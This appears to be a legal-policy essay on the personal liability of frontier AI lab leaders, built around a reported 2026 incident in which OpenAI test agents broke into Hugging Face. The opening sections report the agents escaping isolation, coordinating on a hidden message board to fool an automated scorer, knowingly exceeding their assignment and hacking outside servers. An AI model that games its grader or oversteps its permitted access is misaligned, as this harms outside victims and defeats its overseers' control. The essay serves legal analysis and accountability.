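# How far AI lab leaders should be liable for what their subordinates do

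## Why company leaders seldom answer for what happens below them

When an employee harms someone in the course of a company's business, courts and regulators usually hold the company liable rather than the people who run it. A few branches of law make exceptions. International tribunals can convict military commanders for crimes their troops committed, and American courts can convict the head of a food company over an unsanitary warehouse that someone else was responsible for cleaning. Until July 2026, it was a fairly theoretical question whether such rules should extend to the chief executives, senior officers and directors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

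### The Hugging Face break-in

That month, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, with little step-by-step human direction.) OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was measuring how well its models could hack, and had left off many of the safeguards in its customers' versions. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past both barriers. Between July 11 and July 13 they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems, though no human had told them to. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports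 that agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face described about 17,000 separate actions, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

OpenAI let in three outside researchers for six days, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had been given impossible tasks because of an oversight in the test. The attack seems to have grown out of a joint effort to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were going beyond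 their assignment, but continued anyway. The three researchers studied the agents, not the managers, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. The best independent evidence about the break-in therefore includes almost nothing about who at OpenAI made which decisions.

OpenAI's alarms went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. It has called the episode a "warning shot". Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got into outside systems during tests.

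The legal consequences fell almost entirely on the company. No charge against any individual had become public by early December 2026. Hugging Face did not sue, and partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers this rational for a smaller firm that depends on the rest of the industry. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. Bonta said the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, but according to OpenAI's own report, OpenAI told Hugging Face.

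Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears in all this mainly in headlines. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names him in its title, but the subpoena it announces demands answers from the company. Altman declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on September 30, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The clearest exception is a civil suit on a different matter, which Florida has brought against both OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* presents the suit as the first of its kind.

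### Whose liability, and for what

The law treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and commit crimes. Company liability means the company itself is held responsible, and if a court fines it, the money comes from the shareholders. Personal liability holds an individual responsible, who may face prison, a fine, damages, a ban from office or the loss of a bonus.

Companies are mostly held liable vicariously, which means they answer for someone else's wrong because of their relation to the wrongdoer, without being at fault themselves. If a bakery's driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the bakery, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. Lawyers call this rule for employers respondeat superior, "let the master answer". It applies only if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit.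 Judges once interpreted that scope narrowly. In *Wright v. Wilcox* (1838), a boy climbed onto a moving wagon, the driver sped up, and the boy fell. The court held that the wagon's owner was not liable because he had not agreed to such driving. Modern American courts are more willing to hold employers liable, and they apply the rule to crimes as well as civil wrongs. English criminal law is narrower. In 1971 the House of Lords held that a supermarket's store manager was too junior for his conduct to count as the company's. The test has since widened, but it still requires a senior manager who acted within the scope of their authority.

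Under respondeat superior, the "master" is the firm. A chief executive is an employee just as the driver is, so the doctrine does not make the managers between the wrongdoer and the company liable. To hold one of those managers liable, a claimant or prosecutor must show that the manager was personally at fault or rely on a special rule. The US Supreme Court took the same approach to government in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), refusing to hold senior officials liable for their subordinates' unconstitutional acts merely because they were the superiors. It remains unsettled whether respondeat superior applies at all when the "employee" is software. As Slabe points out, an AI system is neither an employee nor a manager and has no guilty mind to attribute to the firm, which is also why the hacking statutes do not clearly apply.

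Fault comes in degrees, and much of the disagreement about lab leaders is over which degree to require. Driving offers examples, from the highest degree to the lowest. A driver acts with intent if he steers at a pedestrian he wants to hurt. He acts with knowledge if he wants only to get away but drives into a packed crossing, practically certain that he will hit someone. He is reckless if he sees a serious risk and takes it, as when he overtakes on a blind bend. He is negligent if he fails to take ordinary care, such as by changing lanes without checking his mirror, even if he is unaware of the risk. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so he gets a speeding ticket even if his speedometer had failed without his noticing.

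People use these words loosely. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless". At the September hearing, however, Hawley proposed that developers follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it", which is strict liability, two levels below recklessness. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, since the company or individual would have to be at least reckless. But in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Calo explains this as being substantially certain of the crime and building or prompting the system anyway, which is usually classed as knowledge. The difference matters in practice, because it is much easier to imagine evidence that somebody at OpenAI saw a risk of escape and took it than evidence that somebody was sure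 of an escape. Negligence gets easier to prove with time, since, as Calo also remarks, nobody will find it hard to show that such an incident was foreseeable now that one has happened.

The level of fault that a case requires depends largely on the sanction. In a criminal case the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court can then fine a person or a firm, though it can imprison only a person. A conviction also carries condemnation, unlike an award of damages. American courts therefore presume that a crime requires fault where the penalty and the stigma are severe, and they largely confine strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. In a civil case the person harmed, or a state acting for the public, generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or an order. Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender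 of gains and $2,500 for each violation. The total of those penalties depends on what a court counts as one violation. Counting 80 incidents would bring it to $200,000, while counting misled users could make it vastly higher. In a regulatory case the agency that supervises a trade may fine a firm, suspend its licence or bar a manager from the industry, often without a trial.

### How responsibility thins out on the way up

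None of this protects an executive who personally breaks the law. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes an indictment for securities and wire fraud based on alleged sham transactions and falsified disclosures. Prosecutors could treat it as an ordinary fraud case because they alleged that the defendants had deceived people themselves, and the conduct had little to do with AI.

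Leaders are harder to hold liable for harm that starts below them, because a large organisation divides a dangerous decision among many people, and each part can look reasonable to the person responsible for it. One group writes the test, another builds the enclosure for it, a third monitors the alarms, and somebody well above them has set the schedule and budget. A prosecutor who wants to charge an individual has to find one person whose own part was bad enough to justify it.

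Knowledge is fragmented in the same way. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and to the board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on July 4 the security team opened an incident, made repairs and cleared the board without understanding what it was. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet recognize that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. The tests resumed on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new board. OpenAI's blog post concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, wording that would help a negligence claim more than the "could have"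 in the technical report of the same day.

American courts can sometimes treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the bank this way, reasoning that firms could otherwise escape liability by keeping each employee's knowledge separate. English courts reject the idea. Courts do not combine knowledge this way for individuals, so OpenAI's chief executive is not treated as knowing what the on-call engineer knew in June merely because both worked there.

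Prosecutors also have practical reasons to settle with the firm. A company generally wants the case to end, and it can pay from its own funds, promise reforms and carry on trading. TD Bank made such a bargain in 2024, when it pleaded guilty over its failure to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. An executive who faces prison has strong reason to fight, and the prosecutor must then prove what one person knew and when, often by reconstructing it from records the company holds. Getting those records can be slow. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the state, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

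### Who decides what in a frontier lab

AI developers publish little about their internal lines of authority, so any description of them is rough. Research leaders usually direct training, choosing what to train and which behaviour to reward within a computing budget that the chief executive and senior officers set. Safety and testing teams handle evaluation, along with the engineers who build the isolated environments. Internal use, where staff put a model to work before the public sees it, probably has the least formal approval process, and team managers may decide much of it. A security chief is in charge of security in principle, but whoever is on call handles it hour by hour.

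The decision to release a model is the one that most clearly involves a lab's leaders. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of safety leaders from across the company assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. The OpenAI Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which is outside management and oversees the company's practices.

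The model chiefly responsible for the July break-in was a research prototype that nobody meant to release, so it had not reached that gate. The choices that mattered were made earlier and lower down in the company. In training, some agents had received rewards after exploiting their environment. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these evaluations; OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Somebody approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI's accounts of these steps refer to teams and functions, and the company has since promised to define more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in July. Senior leaders shape all of this through the pace they set and the staff they assign to safety, but a decision about pace is hard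 to tie to any one intrusion.

### Five views, from the narrowest reach to the widest

| Who should answer | When | Existing law on the same lines |
|---|---|---|
| The company only | The firm alone answers for harm that its staff or systems cause. | Respondeat superior |
| Leaders who knew | A leader answers for wrongdoing or danger that he or she knew of and allowed. | Ordinary criminal fault |
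| Leaders who failed to control | A leader with the actual ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's wrong answers for not using it. | Superior responsibility in international criminal law |
| Leaders who held the authority | A leader whose post carried the power to prevent or correct a violation answers for it, even without knowing of it. | The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American regulatory law |
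| Leaders who failed a duty assigned in advance | A named executive answers for not taking reasonable steps in an area already assigned to him or her. | Senior-manager regimes in financial regulation |

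## What the law already demands of AI lab leaders

No American law written for AI makes the head of a frontier developer liable for the acts of its staff or agents merely because of that position. At the end of 2026, such leaders could be held liable mostly under much older tort law, company law and anti-hacking statutes. Nearly all of these rules depend on what a leader did, or on what the leader knew and ignored.

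### Taking part in the wrong

An officer who personally commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) is liable for it even if he was acting for the company, and the victim can sue the officer, the company or both. American courts also hold an officer liable if he directs or authorises the wrong, but not if he merely outranks the wrongdoer. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman whose condominium had been burgled put up outdoor lights, and the owners' association ordered her to take them down. An intruder attacked her on the night she switched them off. The California Supreme Court let her sue the association's board members personally for negligence, because they had made the decision themselves and allegedly knew of the danger.

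Criminal law requires more. A person who commits a crime directly must usually have acted knowingly, and an accomplice must have wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two prosecutions that show how much the second requirement matters. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached the advertisers. Its chief executive and another officer pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. Officials had allegedly warned FedEx repeatedly that it was delivering for illegal online pharmacies, but FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A lab that sells a general-purpose model looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

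Prosecutors may also charge a low-level worker rather than anyone higher up. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

Leaders take on another kind of liability when their company sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, directors and the officers who sign a registration statement are personally liable to investors if it contains a material falsehood, unless they can prove that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic has filed for a public offering and warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Section 11 is one of the few laws that already hold lab leaders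 to something close to a negligence standard, but it protects only people who lose money on the shares.

### The suits that name a leader

People who sue lab leaders over harm to users therefore try to show that the leader took part. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, after their teenage son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, killed himself. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents allege that Altman himself moved up the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

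A California court is now handling *Raine* together with similar suits from several counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Newer complaints still name Altman, including the *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which a mother filed in June over her daughter's death. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI and Altman over a man who killed his mother and then himself. However, the argument described in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* was about a parallel case in state court, not Altman's own responsibility. None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on whether he is personally liable.

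Florida goes furthest. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and personally chose which features went into production. The state needs these allegations to support its claim that a Florida court has power over Altman, who lives in California, and because Florida courts generally hold an individual liable for an unfair trade practice only if he took a direct part in it. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the attorney general asked for an order barring both OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The state has also widened an earlier investigation of the company to include possible criminal charges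 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

A case against the founders of Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, came closer to a decision. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google after her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the founders from the case. Tech Justice Law, which worked on Garcia's side, says the judge found jurisdiction over the two men because of their personal involvement in the product. Jurisdiction is only the court's power to hear a claim against someone, and it remained in dispute. In written testimony to the Senate that September, Garcia (2025) cited her reply to Shazeer's renewed motion to dismiss on the same ground. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered what the founders had done.

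The suits over escaped agents differ in that they name only organisations. In November, California Attorney General Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders that would let the state add defendants later. The state blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. Four nonprofits sued five frontier developers the same month, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names no executive either.

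The most likely explanation is the available evidence. A chief executive announces a product release in public, while the approval of an internal test stays inside the company, though this may change. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff warnings about security went unheeded months before the break-in, and that company emails show executives calling for faster testing. A plaintiff who obtained emails like that with someone's name on them could name that person in place of one of the hundred placeholder defendants.

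### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Company law deals most directly with failures to supervise. Delaware's version matters most, since many large American companies are incorporated there, including both OpenAI bodies that California is suing. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for allowing the illegal payments. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, approved a modest settlement but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about breaches of law reaches them.

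Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, typically by ignoring its warnings ("red flags").

Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, and most large companies have adopted such a provision. A shareholder must therefore show what the directors were thinking, usually from board minutes and before getting full access to the company's records. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and for two decades courts dismissed most such claims early.

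*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived claims against directors for failing to oversee their companies. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received warnings about hygiene for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, did not discuss it regularly and had no rule requiring managers to report such problems to it. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that this did not mean the board itself had overseen food safety, a "mission critical" risk for a company that made only ice cream. Boeing's directors later faced a similar claim over the crashes of its 737 MAX and settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

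In a 2023 ruling on McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors, normally within their own area. A chief executive's area is the whole company, and any officer may have to report a serious enough red flag outside their own area. Shareholders had sued McDonald's head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The claim failed weeks later on a procedural ground, because the shareholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue.

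Containing dangerous agents is surely mission critical for a frontier developer, so a lab whose board had no way of hearing about it would be in Blue Bell's position. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee makes that first kind of breach hard to allege. The second kind, consciously ignoring a red flag, requires somebody to have recognized the warning. If OpenAI's leaders really did miss the message board in early July, that may be poor management, but it is close to the opposite of ignoring it consciously.

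Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without approval, even if nobody told them. They cite the Delaware cases *Caremark* and *Marchand* alongside Australian and British law. Their view is plausible under Australian law, which imposes a duty of reasonable care. In Delaware, "ought to have known" describes negligence, and a plaintiff who proved only negligence would lose.

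The claim has two further limits. It belongs to the company, so any damages go to the company and an outsider such as Hugging Face cannot bring it. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to extend the duty from breaches of law to ordinary business risks. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds for neglecting cybersecurity after Russian hackers got into its software and, through it, into its customers' systems. A judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any law. Whether a lab's escaped agents have caused it to break a law therefore also matters to its directors.

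### A hack that no human ordered

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, is the obvious candidate. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Some of its other offences cover damage caused recklessly, but the access must still be intentional. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the July intrusion while it was under way. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, said he would not be looking at a charge under the present statute (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

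The law professor Paul Ohm suggested to the Senate that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the break-in, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The substitution shows well how much depends on the agents not being people. But it would not help a prosecutor build a case against the chief executive, because the confession would be the imaginary employee's and respondeat superior would extend the guilt only to the company.

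Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they could do it, but that by the third or fourth time no company can say so. This seems right as an argument for recklessness. It is a weaker argument for knowledge, which requires practical certainty, so it matters how often agents escape. The 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has admitted would suggest near certainty if they had occurred in a hundred test runs, but not if they had occurred in a million.

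Civil claims meet similar obstacles. The federal act lets victims sue, but not over negligent software design, which many people would say is what went wrong. Duball reports that a class action over the break-in relies instead on California's own computer-access statute, but the main offences in that statute also require the defendant to have acted knowingly. Another California law, AB 316 of 2025, bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly. Some lawmakers want to amend the hacking laws for this reason.

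### Laws written for frontier developers

The newer statutes avoid the problem by regulating what developers do before anything goes wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation from a "large frontier developer", defined as "a person" that has trained a frontier model and, together with any affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In California "a person" can mean a human being, but a salaried chief executive seems unlikely to fit the rest of the definition.

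New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also penalizes the developer. The legislature passed it with penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. The European Union's AI Act sets much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026. A provider may be "a natural or legal person", so the act would cover an individual who put a model on the market alone, but it does not make the managers of a corporate provider liable as managers.

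| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act (EU), general-purpose models | Provider of the model | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California came closer to imposing a personal duty in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with its safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign. Opponents warned that developers could go to prison for misjudging a model. Wiener correctly answered that perjury requires a statement the signer knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have been perjury. He nevertheless removed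 the perjury clause that August, among other concessions to the industry, and kept a signed statement backed only by civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which does not require an officer's certification.

SB 53 could still affect directors through Delaware corporate law. A board that learned the company was ignoring its own published framework, and let it continue, would be tolerating a breach of law, which SolarWinds shareholders could not allege against their board.

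The federal government has preferred to rely on AI companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Under the accord, companies are to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The White House announced no means of enforcement,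 though according to the text "it may make sense to codify" the steps later.

The board committee may matter more than its sponsors intended. Directors who receive an auditor's report that containment is failing can no longer claim that nobody told them, and if they do nothing, a shareholder has some basis for a bad-faith claim. A company that signs and then skips the audits might also face a claim for misleading the public, which is already part of California's case against OpenAI.

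### Personal fines and prison in China

Unlike the American and European statutes, China's Cybersecurity Law has long punished both the company and, separately, the managers and other staff "directly responsible" for a violation. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum personal fine to one million yuan, about $140,000, for violations with the gravest consequences. In 2022 regulators used such powers to fine the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan over its handling of data, and its chief executive and president one million yuan each. The two personal fines together came to about 0.025 percent of the company's, so any deterrent effect they had probably came from naming the executives publicly.

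In September 2025 a Shanghai district court also convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, and a higher court heard their appeal in January 2026. The trial court relied on the instructions the developers had written to bypass the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. An American prosecutor would recognise this reasoning because it holds the two men liable for their own acts.

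## The view that liability should stop at the company

People who hold the narrowest view would keep the usual American arrangement, in which only the company pays, and would reject the Chinese practice of fining both the company and its managers. An executive who personally commits fraud would still go to court. They object to making leaders answer for what other people, or AI agents, did inside the company. Senator Hawley's planned bill mostly follows the same pattern. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking where they apply.

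### Discipline inside the firm

The practical argument for this view is that a company is better placed than a court to judge and discipline its own staff. Within days of an accident, its managers can read the internal messages, question the engineer who was on call and compare her with colleagues in the same job. A criminal court examines the same events years later, through lawyers, and must either convict or acquit. An employer can act sooner and more mildly, by moving someone off a project, withholding a bonus or dismissing them, and it does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the company's own liability is large enough, it has good reason to use these measures.

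The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause and work out for themselves how to prevent it, because they understand the systems' weaknesses far better than regulators do. The company-only view extends this reasoning to staff. The firm should pay, and it should be left to find whoever was careless.

This argument is persuasive when applied to engineers and middle managers, but much less so when applied to a chief executive, who runs the disciplinary system and is unlikely to discipline himself.

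### Guilt for other people's acts

The moral argument is that nobody should be punished for someone else's crime. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the US Supreme Court wrote that "guilt is personal". It upheld a Communist Party member's conviction only because it read the law as requiring active membership, knowledge of the party's illegal aims and an intention to further them.

State courts have applied the principle to employers. In *State v. Guminga* (1986), a waitress served alcohol to a minor, and prosecutors charged the restaurant's owner under a statute that made employers guilty of such sales by their staff. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that this violated due process and that the state could impose only civil penalties. In 1959, Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a tavern owner's fine but threw out his jail sentence.

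These cases are a strong objection to convicting a chief executive merely for being in charge, but they settle little about lab leaders, because most people who want wider liability would hold a leader responsible for his own failure to supervise. A chief executive who reads that containment is failing and does nothing is guilty because of his own inaction. The dispute is then over how serious the failure must be and how much one person at the top of a large company could have done about the problem.

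Company liability also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Slabe observes that convicting a company can cost its investors money and damage its officers' careers. The usual answer is that shareholders chose the investment, can lose no more than they put in, and do not become criminals when the company is convicted.

### Talent, projects and China

A company can insure against damages, and a pension fund with shares in a thousand companies will barely notice one large fine. A leader cannot insure against a prison sentence or divide it among others. A leader who faces prison may therefore turn down projects whose benefits clearly exceed their risks, or take a job abroad.

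Weil concedes that even company liability could push developers towards laxer jurisdictions. A developer that moved would still owe damages to anyone it harmed in a stricter country, but victims might never collect if the developer kept no assets there. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman worries that if damages destroyed an American developer, foreign competitors could pick up its staff and technology.

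Some legislators are mainly concerned about competition with China. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must continue to innovate and not fall behind China, and Senator Rick Scott made much the same point. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) argues that every month matters in this competition and that one bad court ruling could delay American developers by far more than a month.

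But Ball was writing about lawsuits against companies, and the senators about AI policy in general. If their argument is right, it also counts against heavy company liability, so it can't by itself show that liability should stop at the company. Moving to China would also be an odd way to escape personal liability, since its regulators fine managers and one of its courts has imprisoned two chatbot developers. It is more realistic to worry that lab leaders would move to a third country, but nobody has yet tested how many would go.

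### Paying for harm despite taking care

People who hold this view still need companies to be careful, and the simplest way to achieve that is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case similar to the July break-in, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and it escapes from the test environment. The developer would be liable if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

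Weil thinks negligence liability is too weak. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he needed such a large car. A court would likewise ask whether a lab had done the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, a lab could follow every standard practice and still cause a disaster without being negligent.

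Weil would therefore apply strict liability, an old exception to negligence. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger is liable for the harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were. To decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" in this sense, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Weil argues that frontier AI development should qualify. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its model caused would have a reason to hold back a model whose risks exceeded its benefits, even if no regulator had thought of the danger.

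Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of ultrahazardous activities. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) would treat OpenAI's break-ins as ultrahazardous, but he acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered activities that risk physical injury or property damage, while hackers mostly cause financial loss and steal data. Paul Ohm's proposal to the Senate stays closer to tradition. It would impose strict liability for serious physical injury or death, and separately let victims of an agent's cyberattack sue under the federal hacking statute, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

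The best argument against Weil comes from Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though teaching people to program is good. Weil answers such objections by saying that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers will gladly cover the cost through higher prices. But that works only if the developer can charge for the benefits, and many of them go to people who never pay it, such as the future employers of everyone who learned to program. A developer that pays for all of the harm and collects only part of the benefit will release too little.

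Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something that would plainly be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, a jury could infer carelessness from that alone. This seems the better rule for an escaped agent, because the victim would not have to reconstruct what happened inside the lab and a careful developer would still have a defence.

The most detailed strict-liability proposal is a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and it published the bill in July 2026. Only a catastrophe triggers liability, and the bill sets four alternative thresholds:

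| Kind of harm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 or more people |
| Substantial injury or illness | 500 or more people |
| Critical infrastructure | Significant disruption |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion in twelve months |

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months. Only developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run have to pay. The bill leaves that figure in brackets for each state to settle. If several of these developers contributed to the model, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that developer can then recover the others' shares. Users, universities and businesses that only build on the model are exempt. The July break-in killed nobody and probably met none of the thresholds, so the act would have added nothing to Hugging Face's rights.

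The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary for lawmakers, places liability on companies. The bill's definition of a "frontier AI developer" is wider and includes any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. The bill excludes individual board members who lack such authority, which implies that individuals who have it are covered. A court could well read this to include a hands-on chief executive, who would then be strictly liable for a catastrophe, even without fault. That would go further than most proposals for personal liability, and it may be an accident of drafting.

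The bill's ban on passing liability to others has a similar problem. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the act. The ban is aimed at small businesses' contracts with AI companies, but an insurance policy also fits that description.

States may not get the chance to fix such details. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

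### Harm too large for one company

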